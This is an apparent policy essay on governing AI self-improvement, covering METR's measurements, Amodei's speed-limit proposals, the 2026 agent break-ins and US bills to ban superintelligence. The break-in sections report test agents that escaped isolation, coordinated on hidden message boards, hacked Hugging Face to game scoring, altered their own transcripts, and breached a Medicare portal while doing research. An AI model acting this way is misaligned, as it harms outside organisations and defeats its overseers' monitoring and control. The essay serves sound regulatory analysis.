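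In September, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and others published a paper on the subject. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, they wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. The range of signatories is striking because two of them help to run the companies concerned. But METR already struggles to measure tasks of 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents METR's latest results, describes abilities that are getting harder to measure as they improve. The trend is therefore least certain for the long tasks that matter most to the 2028 forecast.

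### Could a regulator check?

METR's study is the best guide to what an official inspection would find. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information before publication, and removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, but the main difficulty is that outsiders have to trust its judgement about evidence they can't see.

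Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would give other companies a roadmap for going faster. He has a point, but Anthropic also has a commercial reason to keep those details secret. A regulator could avoid this conflict by reading everything and keeping the details confidential, as bank supervisors do. That would help the official who has to decide, though the public would be no better informed.

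Self-reported figures become less reliable once investment or regulation depends on them. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when METR did its study, and investors like to hear that a company is speeding up. If the same figure could trigger a ban on training, the company would have an incentive to report a lower one. An inspector therefore needs records that the company keeps for other purposes, such as computer logs of which model ran which job, when each training run ended and how many chips it used. To check an automation index, an inspector could draw 400 tasks at random and have outsiders rate them. If Claude led 26 percent of them, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points.

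The pace of progress is harder to measure. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes 2, so a court could not tell whether a law that applied at twice the old rate had taken effect. Legislators could set a lower threshold or require the company to show that it has not reached the threshold. Either approach would catch some companies that had not doubled their pace. That is acceptable if the law requires them to let inspectors in, but much less so if it requires them to stop work.

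The other problem is delay. METR measured an acceleration that began in October 2025 but did not publish its report until November 2026. Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July, another in August or September and a third in September or October. If an inspector takes eleven weeks to assess a company that produces a model every six weeks, the assessment will be out of date by the time it is finished. A permanent team would do better, because it could update its estimate whenever a training run ended.

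### Two calls to slow down

In an open letter of 28 July 2026 called "Pacing the Frontier", employees of the leading AI companies wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of progress across the whole field (Fortune, 2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop such tools for automated AI development. The programmer Simon Willison counts 1,324 signatories, including Pachocki, Clark and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

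The letter asks for the ability to slow down and leaves open whether anyone should use it. That makes it easy to sign, and OpenAI endorsed it. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the company said that AI might one day speed up its own development so much that the world would need to pace it. The letter's request is also sensible by the standard of the 2016 licensing example, because verification methods take years to develop, cost little compared with a ban, and would be useful even if AI turned out to speed up its own development only slightly.

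On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow the improvement of their models now. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems in July. He feared that a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

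He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about controlling stronger models from the weak ones they had. By 2026 he thought they could learn a great deal in an extra year or two. This is a better argument for delay than most because it includes a use for the time. Outsiders can also check whether a company that slows down is using the delay to do more safety research.

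Amodei's plan has three steps, and each needs something from governments:

- Independent evaluators work inside each company with the access of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this, and Amodei wants governments to require it of its competitors.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Competitors who agree to slow down may break competition law, so governments would have to permit it.
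- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and take seriously the difficulty of checking compliance. Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips from China, which The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists among his conditions for a slowdown.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asked for risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a paced frontier. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that companies would assess the risks before training a model or using it internally, the government could block an unsafe model, and companies would have to meet set safety standards before going further.

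The most original of these ideas is the speed limit, which would make a company wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to develop the next one. Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait, which Amodei said could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The proposal is much milder than a bill by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, which, according to Common Dreams, would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI.

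Ord's mathematics helps explain why a waiting period might work. The wait sets a minimum generation time, which rules out infinite growth whatever the value of r. Officials also wouldn't have to decide how much of the research AI is doing. The trigger is the date a training run ends, and the company's own logs would show whether anyone used the new model too soon.

The effect of a waiting period depends on its length. If model generations come six weeks apart and each depends on the one before, a 14-day wait lengthens the gap to eight weeks and cuts the number of generations per year by a quarter. A wait of 60 to 90 days would cut it by roughly three-fifths to two-thirds. But each generation could still be a larger step than the last, and people could keep working with the previous model during the wait, which may be nearly as good.

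Such a law would have to define what counts as a new model. Companies often train a model further after they start using it, and a company might claim that every version was an update of one that had already completed the waiting period. California's law addresses a similar loophole by counting later rounds of training towards its compute threshold. A speed limit could restart the waiting period whenever further training raised a model's scores on agreed tests by more than a set amount.

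Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, and was about to sell shares. This is a good reason to distrust limits that companies negotiate among themselves, but a weaker objection to Amodei's second essay, in which he asks for a law and says that no one should regard self-regulation as a complete solution.

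The voluntary steps have already run into problems. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz welcomes the evaluators but says companies have not given them the full access of an employee, in order to protect intellectual property. He also doubts that required risk reports would have much effect on a company determined to follow only the letter of the rule. Both problems would remain under a statute unless it specified which records an inspector may see and the penalty for withholding them.

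Lawmakers would also have to decide which companies to cover. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) describes new companies founded to pursue self-improving AI. One, Recursive Superintelligence, has raised hundreds of millions of dollars, and another, Discovery Loop, plans to use its automated research system on its own designs first. Neither needs customers to begin, so a rule that applied only above $500 million in revenue, like California's heavier duties, could miss a company that worked only on self-improving AI.

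## The AI agent break-ins of 2026

When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, he was partly reacting to break-ins by AI agents. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Another OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website in June, and Anthropic's agents had also entered outside organisations' systems. Theorists of superintelligence had long warned that machines might do harm in pursuit of ordinary goals, so the break-ins test whether the singularity framework helps regulators foresee what real systems will do.

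### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent tries to break into a piece of software with a known weakness. To measure the models' full ability, the company switched off some of the safeguards that customers' models have, and relied on an isolated environment to contain the agents. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI traces the trouble to May, when an agent in a training run could not reach a file it needed and left a note asking others to upload it.

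| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left notes for one another on a shared internal service and reached the internet | An internal team saw some of this activity |
| 26–27 June | Took control of the service | On-call staff investigated an alert and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Used the service so heavily that it failed | Took it offline, fixed the known faults and resumed testing on 7 July |
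| 8–13 July | Set up a new message board, reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Noticed suspicious activity on 19 July |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked whether the attacker had affected its data. After the alert on 19 July, OpenAI's staff searched their agents' files and found Hugging Face credentials, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced while responding to the intrusion. OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion on 20 July and told the public on 21 July.

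OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often delegated parts of the work to other agents.

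Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, although early accounts said they wanted the answers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's report still describes them as trying to find solutions online. But within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the codes that count as proof of success. In their written reasoning, they assumed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the codes. They attacked another company to get round this check, which OpenAI had not built.

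The two accounts of the motive imply different precautions. If agents break in to get answers, a company can keep the answers off the internet. But if they break in to understand the scoring, any test with a hidden scoring method could prompt the same behavior.

### Three months to reach the prime minister

The Australian case involved one agent, which OpenAI had asked to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records.

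Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and texts tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of old test and training runs. The company told the government 29 days later, on 10 September, by emailing an address meant for public tip-offs. Staff found the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

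OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had waited because it wanted more facts, and he agreed that the government might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

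On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models. Anadolu Agency reported that Claude models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, and that 15 systems had run a malicious software package from one model. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar break-ins at Australian government sites (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*).

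### What the theorists got right

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with almost any goal would tend to acquire resources and resist interference unless their designers prevented it. The attack on Hugging Face looks like a modest version of this behavior. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, gives her personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She calls the attack "a major warning shot" and says it might be the last one people get.

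The evidence fits her reading in several ways. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks. At least one declined on the grounds that the activity was malicious. An agent that cannot reach its goal by permitted means has a reason to try others, and agents were more likely to take part the harder their task was and the longer they worked on it. ExploitGym contains 898 tasks, and no model has solved 198 of them, probably because some are impossible. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

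OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting faults in their environment, and that they did this more often as training went on. The reward was enough to produce this behaviour, so Mueller's denial that machines have goals of their own does not help much here.

Some of what happened fits the theory less well. Agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to collect information for other agents. Nothing in Russell's example of the coffee robot suggests that it would risk failing to fetch the coffee to help other robots. Theorists had mostly thought about one powerful machine, whereas OpenAI had to deal with hundreds of limited ones that shared what they learned.

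Engineers could also have predicted much of this without any theory of superintelligence, because they had known for a decade that trained systems exploit badly designed rewards, as the racing boat did. The agents did not redesign themselves during the attack, and no intelligence explosion was under way. The break-ins support a claim about how goal-directed systems behave, and someone can accept that claim while rejecting both acceleration and a sharp break.

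### What the security failures explain

Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected to describing an AI as acting on its own. "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards," he said in The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026), adding that the system had followed its instructions. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, made a similar claim to Reuters. He said reviews of the logs showed systems carrying out instructions rather than acting by themselves.

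They are right about responsibility. OpenAI's staff saw parts of the problem in May, June and early July, and each time testing continued or soon resumed. The managers in charge of incident response did not understand why the message board mattered. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by the security firm IANS, describes gaps in monitoring and governance. OpenAI's experiments also suggest that ordinary controls work. With the instructions and software that it uses for ChatGPT, the tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. The reduction is large, but OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests, and one agent was enough to break into Medicare's portal.

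The claim that agents only do as they are told is harder to defend. OpenAI had told the agents to attack particular software inside a test that did not include Hugging Face. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, told The Korea Times that the Hugging Face attack showed the highest level of autonomy yet seen in a language model's cyber operations. The Medicare agent had no instruction to attack anything, so an official who believed the claim would search in vain for the person who gave a bad order.

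The two explanations are compatible. The theory explains why the agents looked for a way out, and the security record explains why they found one and kept using it. The record also looks unlike the sudden surprise that Vinge expected. The behaviour developed over two months, from a note about a missing file to an attack on another company, and OpenAI had several chances to stop it.

Cotra's worry that there may be no further warning depends partly on whether investigators can trust the records. Agents did extensive research into altering the transcripts of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had succeeded in making small alterations to about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors see. An inspector relying on computer logs would need to know which ones an agent can access, and should prefer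 logs the agent can't access.

### Rules that would have helped

A reporting deadline would have shortened part of the delay in the Medicare case. If OpenAI had been required to report the breach within 72 hours of recording it, the government would have known by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach. The report would also have had to go to someone who reads email the same day.

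A duty to report actual break-ins would have produced a report too late to help Hugging Face, since OpenAI disclosed the attack a day after linking it to its own agents. A duty to report near misses might have helped more. OpenAI's staff knew on 27 June that agents in a test had misused an internal service. With a 72-hour deadline, OpenAI would have had to tell an official by 30 June, eight days before the agents gained a new route to the internet. With a 15-day deadline, the report could have arrived as late as 12 July, in the middle of the attack.

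California's existing law, SB 53, would probably not have required such a report. It counts loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, although a separate clause covers models that deceive their developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A legislator could instead require a report whenever an agent gains unauthorised access to a system outside its test, even if no one is harmed. Airlines already report near misses on similar terms, and the case for such a rule does not depend on believing in superintelligence.

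Containment standards have an equally ordinary justification, since laboratories that handle dangerous germs have to follow rules about doors, air filters and waste. A statute could follow OpenAI's new internal procedure, which requires staff to pause an activity after an alert of the most serious kind unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is false. An inspector could test compliance by setting off an alarm and timing the response.

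The framework does affect how widely such a standard should apply. A legislator who saw the July attack purely as a cybersecurity failure might regulate only tests of hacking ability, because in those tests safeguards were off and agents had orders to attack. That rule would have missed the Medicare agent, which was doing desk research. A legislator who expected agents to use harmful means for harmless goals would rightly have covered any capable agent with access to tools.

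Outside evaluators can discover things, such as why agents joined an attack, that a deadline or a sealed room would not reveal. METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with permission to run the models and analyse training data. It has documented 44 incidents involving agents from major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. An ordinary security audit would not usually examine what goals a program had learned, so this remedy owes more to the singularity framework than the others do.

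METR's own study shows why such access should not depend on an invitation. OpenAI set the dates the study covered, which excluded the events of May, and could redact anything that was not public. The investigators were not paid, though they used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also admit that, while drafting, they considered whether their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. A reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* suggests compulsory investigations above a set level of severity, which would be a clearer trigger than a company's willingness to cooperate. Under this proposal, investigators would have access like that of American air-crash investigators.

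Liability would give companies a reason to prevent break-ins even when legislators had not foreseen their exact form. Computer-crime law usually requires intent, and nobody at OpenAI intended to enter the Medicare portal. Strict liability would avoid that problem, as it would have for the European Parliament's care robot. But it works best when victims know about the damage and can put a price on it. The Australian government did not know about the break-in for almost three months and apparently lost very little. A fixed penalty for each unreported break-in would suit such cases better than compensation.

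At the hearing, Kwon advised Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this kind of resilience, and it would also help against criminals, but it leaves the victims to pay for a risk the developer created.

### The official responses

The FTC opened its inquiry in the summer and confirmed it on 30 September. Capelouto and Gold (2026) report in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the inquiry covers METR as well as the two companies. In October the agency demanded documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and on 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The agency can investigate conduct that is unfair to consumers or deceives them, as Curi (2026) explains in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. These powers are hard to apply to the break-ins,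 because neither Hugging Face nor Medicare was harmed as a chatbot customer. The FTC could more easily challenge a company's public promises about safety. By 4 November the agency had announced no formal action against either company.

A federal task force that Ferguson co-chairs has ordered AI companies to report safety incidents immediately, which is stricter than any state deadline. Senator Josh Hawley opened a separate inquiry into OpenAI in September, calling its leaders' decisions "reckless" and citing recent warnings about existential risk (Kapko 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). He could have made the same demands based on the missed alerts alone. California has since sued OpenAI, alleging that it knowingly developed models without necessary safeguards and misled the public. The suit cites the Hugging Face attack, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster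 Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*.

By December the European Commission had only requested information. Australia has set up a task force and a rapid review of the breach, and is considering compulsory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. The affair has also strengthened the Australian government's case for an AI safety law in 2027. OpenAI has begun to monitor its training runs in real time. Shortly before the October hearing, one of its agents broke into a New South Wales government system, and the company told the state within 48 hours.

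## The American bills to ban superintelligence, and the voluntary accord

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. OpenAI began releasing its strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, the same day. The sponsors unveiled the bill itself, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House), on 23 September. The day before, President Trump had promised the United Nations that he would encourage superintelligence. A week later, he signed an accord with six companies that has the term in its title but does not bind the companies.

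The frontier laws in Europe and the American states do not use the term "superintelligence". The Sanders–Casar bill uses it to define a crime, so developers, prosecutors and juries would all have to know what it means.

### Earlier attempts

A year earlier Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had proposed to study superintelligence before banning anything. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would make developers submit advanced systems to a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Congress Docket gives the threshold for these systems as 10^26 operations, though Congress could replace it by approving a new definition from the energy secretary. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the programme would assess systems that can work alone for long periods, match or exceed human cognition in most domains, and perhaps modify themselves to escape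 control. These phrases are vague, but officials would only use them to decide what to examine and report to Congress. They would also have to draw up options for managing superintelligence, including nationalisation.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support for doing it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. People with so little in common could agree partly because the statement left out legal details, such as what a prosecutor would have to prove.

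MIRI supplied some of that detail in a draft treaty a month later. The treaty would prohibit training with more than 10^24 operations and require tracking of large collections of chips, so inspectors would never have to recognise a superintelligence. But the limit is low enough to prohibit models much weaker than those people now use at work. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about six times the limit.

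Sanders first proposed an even more visible trigger, the construction of new data centres. His *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. Senate in March, would stop this construction until Congress passes a law protecting the public from AI. However, a company could still train a dangerous model in existing data centres.

In July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a narrower rule, the AI Kill Switch Act. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026). An inspector could check this by ordering a test shutdown, and nobody would have to decide whether the system was superintelligent.

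### What the Sanders–Casar bill would do

Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints the sponsors' press release of 23 September, which defines superintelligence in two ways. A system qualifies if it "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", or if it has "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government".

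Three weeks earlier the performance test had been much wider. Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", as well as systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level.

The proposed ban on superintelligence would be permanent. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, nobody could develop, deploy, acquire or distribute a superintelligence. Casar also drew attention to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists these as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions.

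A separate, temporary pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, the figure at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone has been able to download since July 2024. The pause would therefore stop companies from developing new models even at a scale Meta reached two years before the bill. It would also hold back improvements to the general-purpose models that medical researchers increasingly use, although Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs.

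The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had written safety rules. AI companies would therefore want the department to open quickly, although industries normally benefit when regulation is delayed. An official who opposed advanced AI altogether could prolong the pause by writing no rules.

Once the rules existed, a company would have to submit a plan to the department before developing an advanced system and get its approval before deploying it. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. That duty makes sense if the system is still confined to machines its developer controls, but if a system capable of disempowering humanity had already copied itself elsewhere, a destruction order would probably come too late.

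Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. The sponsors compare the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A prosecutor in a nuclear case can point to measurable properties that distinguish enriched uranium from the fuel in a power station, but the sponsors' definition of superintelligence offers no comparable measurement.

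### Khanna's ban on self-improvement

Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley in the House, supports the Sanders–Casar bill and has also planned another, the Human Control Over AI Act. He described it to CNBC on 28 September but does not appear to have introduced it by early December. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) gives the main points of the summary that Khanna shared. The bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. The ban would last until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity.

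Khanna would regulate a process, while Sanders and Casar would regulate a level of ability. His approach is closer to I. J. Good's argument, and it gives inspectors something to look for. For example, a log that a model can't edit should show whether the model has changed its own shutdown controls.

Self-improvement is harder to identify. Khanna described it as "AI that can train itself" and said that nobody can build such a system yet (IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*). Today's models already do part of the work of training their successors, so he must mean a system that does nearly all of it. He has not said how much of the work humans would have to do for a developer to comply with the law.

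His agency would license the training and deployment of frontier models, place independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory, set standards for test environments and kill switches, and regulate advanced chips. Stan says the agency would focus on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. If the statute named only those four, it would miss the new companies whose whole business is self-improving AI.

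Khanna also wants criminal penalties for employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems. These offences are much clearer than the offence of building a superintelligence, because an engineer knows when she has switched off a log. But testers often have to switch off safeguards to find out what harm a model can do, as OpenAI did before the attack on Hugging Face. The agency would need a way to authorise such tests, because otherwise the people best placed to discover a danger could be committing a crime.

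### Three systems

The table shows how these proposals would most naturally apply to three systems. The Sanders–Casar bill has two columns because its sponsors describe it in two ways that lead to different results.

| System | Sponsors' summary, 3 September | Sponsors' release, 23 September | Khanna's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A present frontier model | Probably illegal | Unclear | Legal while people direct its training |
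| A system superhuman only in mathematics | Probably legal | Legal unless its mathematics is dangerous | Legal |
| An AI that writes most of its successor's code | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

In early September, the definition of superintelligence covered any model that matched people across a broad range of tasks, and a jury could easily have decided that a current frontier model did. By 23 September, a model had to exceed people across most domains. This change of a few words probably spares many current products, and it could determine whether a developer can legally sell a chatbot or goes to prison for it.

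The later wording still doesn't specify which humans a model must exceed. A frontier model is better than an average adult at chemistry, contract law and Portuguese, but it might be worse than a leading chemist, a leading lawyer and a native speaker in their respective fields. Chalmers called machines at these two levels AI and AI+, and a statute would have to choose between them. It would also have to specify the test conditions, since a model that can search the web and spend a thousand dollars on one question does much better than the same model answering immediately from memory.

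Read literally, Casar's list of precursor characteristics would ban systems that come nowhere near the performance test, and these could include frontier models. A model that can write convincing dialogue for a con man has some capacity to deceive humans. One that saves notes to itself and follows them the next day has, in a loose sense, modified how it functions. Drafters could avoid this by specifying deception of the model's own developers, or changes to its safety controls.

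Whether the mathematical system counts as superintelligence under the bill depends on who lists the domains, because the bill requires a system to be ahead of people in most of them. If an official divides thinking into ten domains and mathematics is one, the system is ahead in only that one. Another official might list twelve branches of mathematics alongside nine other subjects, which would put the system ahead in 12 of 21 domains, a majority.

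A narrow system can still be dangerous. Much of the encryption that protects banks and governments depends on the difficulty of certain mathematical problems. A system that found a fast way to solve them could do enormous damage without knowing any law or chemistry. The danger test might apply to such a system, but a court would have to decide whether being able to break a government's codes amounts to being able to overthrow that government.

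The third system already exists in some form. Anthropic has said that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company accepted in May 2026, although writing code is only part of AI research. Under the performance test, this matters only if the system also beats people in most other domains. Yet in the sponsors' release, Casar said the bill would immediately halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans", and he told reporters that recursive self-improvement was a critical target, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. "Instead of humans" probably doesn't describe a company whose engineers choose the goals and check the results while Claude writes most of the code. But the same company could let Claude write 99 percent of the code and choose the experiments, with an engineer approving them in batches. Neither Casar nor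 Khanna has said where between these two arrangements the law would apply.

### What a developer could not know

Suppose a company plans to train a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, slightly below the threshold for the pause. It expects the model to equal a good graduate in most academic subjects and asks its lawyers whether the ban on superintelligence applies. They would need to know which people to compare the model with, which subjects count and what tools the model may use. They would also need test results, which won't exist until the company has trained the model.

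Engineers can predict some of those results from smaller models, but particular abilities still surprise them. If the finished model turned out to exceed people in most domains, the company would already have developed a superintelligence. A compute threshold avoids this problem because a developer can calculate how much compute it will use before training begins.

American courts can strike down a criminal law that does not give people fair notice of what it forbids. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law because judges could not tell which crimes carried a "serious potential risk" of injury. The Court added that a jury can usually apply a loose standard such as "substantial risk" to something a particular person did. A prosecutor would rely on this, since the jury would be judging a real model. The defence would answer that nobody had told the developer how capable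 a model could be before it became illegal.

The bill does give individuals some protection. Tom's Guide explains that prison terms would apply to certain company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who violate the law recklessly. In American criminal law, recklessness generally means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so an engineer whose model surprised everyone should be safe, but not an executive whose safety team had warned that the next model might take over the company's computers. However, if the dispute is over whether a model beats people in 49 or 51 percent of domains, nobody can say what risk the executive ignored.

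### Could an expert agency fill the gap?

The best reply to these problems is that Congress can leave them to an agency. American law requires new drugs to be safe and effective, which is also vague, and the Food and Drug Administration applies that standard through trials with stated numbers of patients and agreed measures of success. A company that fails to convince the agency cannot sell the drug, but it has not committed a crime by trying. Similarly, a Department of Artificial Intelligence could publish tests and tell each developer, before training and again before release, whether a model is acceptable.

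The department could make the performance test fairly concrete. The Department of Labor already maintains a database of about 900 occupations and their tasks. Officials could select the tasks that need no physical work, have models and experienced professionals attempt the same samples under the same budget, and set the threshold at beating the median professional in more than half the occupations. People would argue about the choice of tasks, but a developer could run the tests and know roughly how close its model was to the threshold.

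The danger test would need different measures, since no laboratory can safely check whether a model can overthrow a government. Officials could test for the abilities an overthrow would require, such as breaking into defended networks, resisting shutdown and acquiring computing power unnoticed. They would also have to guard against models that detect a test and behave differently during it, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests.

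Congress would have to give the department this power explicitly. Courts usually accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law until 2024, when the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. A company could now ask a judge to decide independently what "most domains" means, unless the statute clearly leaves the question to the department. Hawley and Blumenthal's arrangement, in which the energy secretary proposes a new definition and Congress approves it, would be slower but easier to defend in court.

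This reply is convincing for licences but much less so for prison terms, at least until the department publishes its tests. It also makes the word "superintelligence" less necessary, because if the rule is really a set of tests with pass marks, Congress could write a law about those tests without using the word. Sanders and Casar would still need it to tell the department that some systems must stay illegal however good their safeguards become. Whether that is wise depends on whether anyone will ever learn to control those systems, and the Statement on Superintelligence allowed for people changing their minds.

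### Enforcement, rivals and state power

Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea* reports the objection that a ban would be unenforceable because superintelligence is an evolving form of knowledge, and the United States can no more outlaw computational reasoning than mathematics. This objection overstates the difficulty of enforcing the bill's compute threshold. 10^25 operations take about 5.7 million chip-hours at the speed the European Commission assumes for an H100 chip in a training run. A company with 10,000 chips would need 24 days, and one with 100 would need about six and a half years. An agency that knew where the large collections of chips were could therefore find most violators.

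The objection becomes stronger as methods improve. If a developer could get the same ability with a hundredth of the operations, the company with 100 chips would need only 24 days, and the agency would have to watch thousands of small businesses and university departments. A permanent ban would have to keep working under those conditions, but a temporary pause might end before they arise.

House Speaker Mike Johnson objects that restrictions would help China. He told CNN, "We will lose the race to China", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026). An article that Inside Telecom summarises likewise calls restricting superintelligence "unilateral disarmament". Years before anyone drafted a bill, the officers at West Point told Chalmers they expected no American restraint for the same reason.

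How far this counts against a ban depends on whether the first country to build superintelligence could control it. Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". If that is right, a country that stops alone may give its rival a decisive advantage. Sanders expects a superintelligence to act independently of its makers, and if so, the country that builds it first gains nothing worth having. Both men take superintelligence seriously, so the forecast that machines will overtake people does not settle their dispute.

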